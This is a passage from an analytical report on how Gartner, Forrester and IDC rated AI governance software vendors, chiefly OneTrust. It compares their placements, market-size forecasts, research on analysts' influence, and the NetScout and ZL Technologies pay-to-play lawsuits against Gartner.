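OneTrust's silence is stronger evidence here than it was for Gartner's market guides. In November 2025 the company issued a press release about its place in a different IDC MarketScape, and it would almost certainly have done the same if IDC had named it a Leader in AI governance a few weeks later. The silence is consistent with a lower placement or no placement.

IDC's comments on the market suggest that a product like OneTrust's might have lost marks for relying on manual work. IDC expected platforms that automate compliance and monitoring to displace older suppliers that rely on manual or disconnected processes. It praised SUPERWISE for basing its compliance reports on what AI systems did "rather than documentation or manual assessments". OneTrust's early product depended heavily on assessments that users filled in, though the company had automated more of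 this work by 2025.

Other parts of IDC's advice favour a vendor like OneTrust. IDC told buyers to look for automated tracking of regulations, a single store of compliance evidence and connections to many other systems. It also warned against vendors tied closely to one cloud provider. OneTrust does not run a cloud business, whereas IDC listed possible lock-in as a challenge even for Microsoft, one of its Leaders.

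### The IDC reports that named OneTrust a Leader

In the November press release, OneTrust (2025) reports that IDC assessed 16 vendors of data privacy compliance software, named OneTrust a Leader and recognised its "deep AI governance and automation", among other strengths. On its download page, OneTrust quotes IDC describing a "broad but integrated platform" for privacy, consent, data governance and AI risk.

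IDC evidently counted AI governance in OneTrust's favour, as Forrester did in its privacy Wave. But this MarketScape covers privacy software, so OneTrust's placement as a Leader shows that its AI features compare well with those of other privacy companies. It doesn't show how they compare with Credo AI's or IBM's.

IDC also named OneTrust a Leader in its 2025 MarketScape for GRC software, according to TechIntelPro, which reports praise for a comprehensive, AI-enhanced product. Such software uses AI to do compliance work, such as filling in an assessment, whereas governing AI means controlling the customer's own AI systems. A vendor can do compliance work well with AI without governing AI, so this placement is even weaker evidence about OneTrust's AI governance product.

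### Four vendors across the three firms

The table compares only the reports devoted to AI governance. The Gartner positions come from OneTrust's *Gartner Magic Quadrant for AI Governance Platforms 2026 Report*, and Spotlight is the source for the two exclusions from Forrester's Wave. "Not found" means that no placement is public; IDC may still have included the vendor.

| Vendor | Forrester Wave, Q3 2025 | IDC MarketScape, December 2025 | Gartner Magic Quadrant, June 2026 |
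|---|---|---|---|
| OneTrust | Left out | Not found | Visionary, near the top of the quadrant |
| Credo AI | Leader | Not found | Visionary, lower than OneTrust |
| ModelOp | Left out | Not found | Visionary, slightly lower than OneTrust |
| IBM | Leader | Leader | Leader |

IBM's result is the easiest to interpret. IBM was a Leader under three definitions of the market over about a year, so its standing does not depend much on any one firm's method.

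OneTrust's results depend partly on when each firm assessed it. Thirteen months passed between Forrester's cut-off and the Magic Quadrant, and the product may have become more complete in that time. According to OneTrust, Gartner considered its workflows a strength through to runtime enforcement. ModelOp's position changed too, from missing the Wave to appearing in the Magic Quadrant. Forrester's reported objections to ModelOp had concerned its visibility to buyers, which can change in a year.

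Differences in market definition matter most for IDC. Gartner treats platforms for building models as a neighbouring market, whereas IDC's Leaders include Microsoft and Dataiku, which both sell such platforms. IDC assessed Microsoft on four products combined, including its AI development platform. Microsoft is not among Gartner's 13 vendors. If IDC did assess OneTrust, it compared OneTrust with companies that own the systems where customers build their AI.

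The product that OneTrust launched in 2023 centered on an inventory and risk assessments, the two functions in Forrester's market definition. That definition therefore does little to explain OneTrust's absence from the Forrester Wave. Forrester apparently decided that OneTrust had not progressed far enough in that market.

Forrester and Gartner differed most clearly on OneTrust and Credo AI. Forrester made Credo AI a Leader and did not consider OneTrust ready for evaluation, while Gartner put OneTrust above Credo AI on ability to execute. Some of the difference may come from the later date of Gartner's report, and some from its criteria, since its measure of execution includes the vendor's viability, which would help a large, established company. But Forrester also gave weight to adoption, and gave Credo AI full marks for it, so the two firms probably did disagree about which company was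 better placed to serve large customers. We can't tell how far they disagreed, because Forrester never scored OneTrust in this market.

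## How analyst categories affected vendors and market estimates

OneTrust has used Gartner's language since it launched its AI governance product. In 2023 it quoted one sentence of Gartner's research. By June 2026 it was calling parts of the product by the names Gartner used when scoring them.

### OneTrust's use of Gartner's terms

The Gartner sentence quoted in the 2023 launch text came from a note of 7 December 2022 by Avivah Litan, Svetlana Sicular and others, according to a footnote in Utility Analytics' repost of the text, *AI Governance Empowers Organizations to Mitigate Risks in AI* (2023). Gartner advised leaders to address "fairness, transparency, explainability, reliability, privacy and security" if they want AI projects to succeed and grow. This is a reason to govern AI, but it doesn't specify what the software should do. OneTrust described its three functions in ordinary words: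 inventory, assess risk and monitor.

By 2026, OneTrust's language resembled Gartner's much more closely. Gartner's *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026), published on 17 February, is an interview with Lauren Kornutick, lead author of the company's guide to AI governance platforms. Kornutick said that "point-in-time audits are simply not enough" and called for continuous monitoring and policy enforcement at runtime. On 9 March, OneTrust (2026) announced that its product was moving "from point-in-time compliance to continuous, run-time control". It issued the release at Gartner's Data & Analytics Summit in Orlando, which Gartner had advertised below the interview.

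The March release covered three additions:

- a tool that continuously finds and registers AI agents, models and data sets;
- a library of ready-made policies, with monitoring of whether models and agents comply;
- guardrail enforcement, which checks AI systems' protective settings, detects violations and can block or limit the exposure of personal data.

OneTrust presented the monitoring and enforcement as new. They came ten months too late for Forrester's Wave but probably in time for Gartner's Magic Quadrant. OneTrust does not say how much of the blocking its own software does and how much it leaves to guardrails in platforms such as Amazon Bedrock and Google Vertex.

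The table compares the feature names in Iyer's June blog post with the features Gartner listed as mandatory in November 2025 and the capabilities it scored in June 2026.

| OneTrust's name, June 2026 | Gartner's name | Match |
|---|---|---|
| AI Discovery and Registry | AI Discovery and Registry (2026) | Same |
| Dynamic Risk Scoring | Dynamic risk scoring (2026) | Same |
| AI Usage Reporting | AI usage reporting (2026) | Same |
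| Workflow and Approvals | Workflow and approvals (2025) | Same |
| Data Usage Mapping | Data usage mapping (2025) | Same |
| Evidence Collection and Audit Trail | Evidence collection; audit (2025) | OneTrust joins two features |
| Runtime enforcement | Automated policy compliance and enforcement at runtime (2025); Policy Management and Enforcement (2026) | Similar function, different wording |

Some of these phrases are ordinary enough that a vendor could have chosen them independently. "AI Discovery and Registry" is better evidence of borrowing. Gartner called this feature an inventory or catalogue in November 2025, and OneTrust called its version "AI Agent Detection & Inventory" in March 2026, but both had switched to the new name by late June.

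Iyer's post came out five days after the Critical Capabilities report, so a vendor could have renamed a feature in response but not built one. But vendors can learn Gartner's criteria much earlier. Gartner sent vendors the criteria for a 2014 Magic Quadrant on network monitoring six months before publishing it, according to *Netscout Systems, Inc. v. Gartner, Inc.*, a 2020 Connecticut Supreme Court ruling on a vendor's lawsuit. If Gartner followed a similar schedule for AI governance, OneTrust would have received the criteria in about December 2025, before its March release.

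### Whether Gartner shaped the product

The dates are consistent with Gartner influencing what OneTrust built. Gartner made runtime enforcement a mandatory feature of AI TRiSM products in February 2025 and of AI governance platforms that November. OneTrust announced its own runtime enforcement feature four months later.

But OneTrust had good reasons to add enforcement anyway. Security companies were already selling runtime products when Gartner described the market, and OneTrust's 2023 product already monitored models and alerted staff. Customers were also adopting AI agents, which can act between scheduled reviews. Iyer cites OneTrust research in which 73% of respondents said AI had exposed critical gaps in visibility, collaboration and policy enforcement. Iyer doesn't say who the respondents were or how many took part, so this is weak, though plausible, evidence of demand.

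Vendors can also influence analysts. They brief Gartner on their products and plans, so a requirement in a Gartner report may have started as a feature that several vendors were already developing.

OneTrust very probably took some names from Gartner. The evidence that it also took features is much weaker, because customer demand would have produced the same sequence. Product plans or customer requests from before February 2025 could help settle the question, but none are public.

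### Research on analysts' influence

In *The Sociology of a Market Analysis Tool*, Neil Pollock and Robin Williams of the University of Edinburgh ask whether Gartner's Magic Quadrant is "performative", meaning that it changes the market it describes. They followed one customer's dealings with Gartner for a year. They read hundreds of the customer's emails, attended industry events, and interviewed vendors and IT staff.

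The customer, an IT manager given the pseudonym Sergio, had bought software from a vendor, "SoftCo", that Gartner rated poorly on ability to execute. Gartner was watching SoftCo's installations at three organisations, including Sergio's, and he used this to press SoftCo for help. He said SoftCo assigned highly competent staff to his project.

Sergio feared that a delay would confirm Gartner's low opinion of SoftCo. He postponed the launch once, then launched the system with unresolved problems and had to shut it down for several days. He told Gartner that the project was going well and that he had delayed the launch to allow more testing. In the next Magic Quadrant, SoftCo moved up slightly on execution but kept the same rank.

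Gartner's criteria changed how a vendor assigned staff and how a customer ran a project, even though Sergio privately doubted some of Gartner's judgements. His lobbying had little visible effect on the rating. The study shows how an analyst firm can influence a market, but it covers one customer in one sector, so it can't show how common such influence is.

A second study gives more support to the view that analysts record existing demand. Pollock and Williams (2009), in *Constructing IT Markets*, observed a British city council choosing customer relationship management (CRM) software in 2000 and 2001. Some staff favoured a young company, "NewVendor", but a Gartner analyst's list of about 500 CRM suppliers did not include it, and the analyst warned that the council would be a guinea pig.

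NewVendor replied that analysts had no category for its product. Gartner answered that rivals already offered most of the same functions. It also said 80–90% of its information came directly from clients, none of whom had asked it to arrange a briefing from NewVendor. A second Gartner analyst later met NewVendor and advised the council not to read too much into the company's absence from the list.

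If Gartner describes its sources accurately, its categories largely reflect what buyers ask about. But buyers also learn from analysts which vendors to ask about, so a vendor outside the usual categories may stay unknown to them. OneTrust may have had a similar problem at Forrester, which reportedly left it out of the AI governance Wave partly because too few clients mentioned it.

According to the same study, Gartner coined the term "enterprise resource planning" (ERP) around 1990 for software that runs a company's core operations. In 2000 Gartner declared ERP dead and announced a successor, ERP II. Vendors quickly relabelled their existing packages, but Pollock and Williams cite a later assessment that called the results "ERP-1.5". OneTrust's new feature names could also be partly relabelling, although its March release does describe new functions.

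### Market boundaries and spending forecasts

Analyst firms also set the boundaries between markets, sometimes for reasons unrelated to the products. Pollock (2016), in *Who's really shaping the digital future?*, argues that Gartner created some markets because a Magic Quadrant had become too crowded to read. Pollock says a useful chart holds roughly 10 to 25 vendors. When the social software chart became too cluttered, Gartner divided the market into three, each with its own chart. Pollock calls the results "prosthetic markets" and suspects there are many, but has no count.

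AI governance fits Pollock's account only partly, at most. Gartner's 13 vendors are within Pollock's range, but Gartner had no overcrowded chart to divide because AI TRiSM never had a Magic Quadrant.

Boundaries have a large effect on estimates of market size. The table gives three forecasts, with amounts calculated from Forrester's growth rate marked "about".

| Forecast | Market | 2026 | 2027 | 2030 |
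|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner, February 2026 | AI governance | $492 million | None published | Over $1 billion |
| Gartner, August 2026 | AI governance platforms | $275 million | $462 million | None published |
| Forrester, 2024 to 2030 | Off-the-shelf AI governance software | About $5.5 billion | About $7.2 billion | $15.8 billion |

Gartner's February forecast for 2026 is 1.8 times its August forecast for that year and also exceeds its August forecast for 2027.

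The August figure comes from Gartner (2026), a forecast for software that secures AI. Gartner expects that market to reach $2.8 billion in 2026, so governance platforms account for a little under 10% of it. The forecast lists them separately from AI application security ($508 million), AI usage control ($433 million), AI gateways ($251 million) and a large "other" category.

A narrower definition may explain the lower number. Gartner's February figure was for "AI governance", which could include spending on things other than platforms, although the headline referred to a market for platforms. Gartner may also have moved some products into neighbouring segments. Adding AI gateways to governance platforms gives $526 million, which exceeds the February figure. Or Gartner may have lowered its estimate. It does not publicly reconcile the figures.

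The two forecasts could still be consistent for 2030. To pass $1 billion that year, spending on governance platforms would have to grow by about 29% a year after 2027, well below the 68% growth that Gartner expects for 2027.

In the same February text, Gartner says that AI regulation will drive "$1 billion in total compliance spend" by 2030. That total could include lawyers and staff as well as software, and Gartner doesn't explain how it relates to its forecast for AI governance.

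Forrester's *AI Governance Software Spend Will See 30% CAGR From 2024 To 2030* forecasts spending of $15.8 billion in 2030. Gartner's forecast is for spending to pass $1 billion, so Forrester's figure is almost 16 times as large, or less if spending goes well past $1 billion. Growth of 30% a year to Forrester's figure implies a market of about $3.3 billion in 2024 and $5.5 billion in 2026. The 2026 amount is 11 times Gartner's February figure for that year and 20 times its August one. Because the gap is already wide in 2026, most of it must come from what the two firms count rather than how fast they expect spending to grow.

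Forrester says its forecast covers off-the-shelf software, which excludes tools that companies build for themselves. It also expects products for governing models, data, privacy and cybersecurity to merge. If its total includes some of those products, part of OneTrust's privacy and data business would count towards Forrester's market but not Gartner's. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because the public summary does not list the products included.

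Vendors' pricing makes the boundary harder to draw. Some companies include AI governance in a larger compliance product at no extra cost, so there is no separate sale to count. Gartner prefers to treat AI governance as a separate purchase. Kornutick said that traditional governance, risk and compliance tools cannot handle AI's particular risks. Gartner also reports that, in a survey of 360 organisations, those with AI governance platforms were 3.4 times more likely to govern AI very effectively. But organisations that already take governance seriously are probably more likely to buy a platform, so the survey does not show that the software caused the difference.

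In its August forecast, Gartner expects major vendors to keep their lead in governance platforms by adding AI features or integrating specialised products, while start-ups are more prominent in application security and usage control. This should help OneTrust compete with smaller specialists, but it may help IBM and ServiceNow more.

### The conflict-of-interest complaint

Critics have long accused Gartner of favouring companies that pay for its services, and two vendors sued it over their ratings.

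ZL Technologies, a software company, sued Gartner for defamation and trade libel after Gartner classed it as a Niche Player in a Magic Quadrant report. A judge dismissed the complaint but let ZL amend it. According to Research Live (2010), the amended complaint alleged an "inherent conflict of interest" because Gartner does business with many of the firms it reviews. The judge dismissed that complaint too, and ZL lost its appeal in *ZL Technologies, Inc. v. Gartner Group, Inc* (2011), where the Ninth Circuit held that a Magic Quadrant placement is an opinion that nobody can prove true or false.

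The court's reasoning also implies limits on what a buyer can learn from a placement. The court noted that only one of the 15 criteria directly concerned the product or service, and saw no indication that Gartner had tested products. Gartner relied on conversations with customers and on references that vendors supplied.

NetScout, which sells network monitoring software, made a more detailed accusation after Gartner rated it a Challenger in 2014. It alleged that Gartner had a "pay-to-play" business model that rewarded heavy spenders, according to Nicastro's *Vendor Sues Gartner Over Magic Quadrant 'Pay to Play' Model*. NetScout sued for defamation and under Connecticut's unfair trade practices law. The trial court refused to dismiss the case in December 2015, according to APMdigest's *Connecticut Court Issues Decision in Favor of NetScout*, but ruled for Gartner in 2017. The state's supreme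 court upheld that ruling in January 2020.

In the case, the Connecticut Supreme Court described Gartner analysts who sold and delivered consulting to vendors while also helping to decide those vendors' ratings. Gartner judged the analysts partly on the revenue they generated, including consulting sales. In 2013 the lead analyst complained in emails that NetScout, unlike its competitors, did not buy Gartner's advisory services.

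The sequence of drafts also looked bad for Gartner. NetScout was in the Leaders quadrant on 2 December 2013. The next day, it declined an advisory session that Gartner had proposed. A draft of 4 December put NetScout on the line between Leaders and Challengers. On 5 December, the analyst wrote that he had "tweaked some of the weightings to give us better control", which moved NetScout further into the Challengers quadrant.

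But other evidence counts against the accusation. Almost every vendor's position worsened as the analysts revised the chart, and NetScout's position relative to the others stayed roughly the same. The two vendors that spent most on consulting ranked about level with NetScout or below it, and NetScout's expert found a link between spending and ratings only by leaving those two out. The court also found no sign in the emails that spending had motivated the changes.

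The judges concluded that the ratings were opinions and that NetScout had no credible evidence of a pay-to-play scheme. They likened Gartner's claims of objectivity to puffery, meaning promotional statements too vague to prove true or false.

After the trial court's decision in the NetScout case, Gartner (2017) denied being "pay for play" and pointed to its peer review and management checks. After the appeal, Gartner (2020) said the case had "affirmed the independence and objectivity of our research", but the court had ruled only that NetScout failed to show otherwise. Peer review is a limited safeguard, since several of Gartner's reviewers had questioned NetScout's placement as a Challenger but Gartner kept it there.

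People who have worked as Gartner analysts also deny that vendors can buy ratings directly. In CloudPundit's *Vendors, Magic Quadrants, and client status* (2012), a Gartner analyst writes that analysts do not care whether a vendor is a client or will buy reprints, and that pressure from Gartner's sales staff can bring closer scrutiny. In Securosis' *The Gartner Tax and Magic Quadrants*, a former analyst writes that "money doesn't directly buy results". Both know the process well, but the first had an interest in defending Gartner, and the claim that analysts are indifferent to client status is hard to reconcile with the emails in the NetScout case.

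Paying clients could still gain an indirect advantage. Advisory sessions give a vendor more time with analysts and a better idea of what those analysts want to see. The former analyst helped vendors understand this after leaving Gartner. Gartner also lists "vendor engagement" among the data it uses to decide which companies are relevant enough to include, but it does not publicly explain what the term covers.

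Analyst firms also earn money by licensing reprints of their reports to vendors. More than 4,000 Gartner subscribers viewed the 2014 report on network monitoring, while the online reprints drew about 18,700 views. Vendors have most reason to license reports that rate them well, so the public is more likely to see favourable reports.

OneTrust offers the 2026 Magic Quadrant on its website, so it presumably pays Gartner for a reprint licence. Whether it also buys Gartner's advice is unconfirmed, and there is no public evidence that any payment affected its placement.
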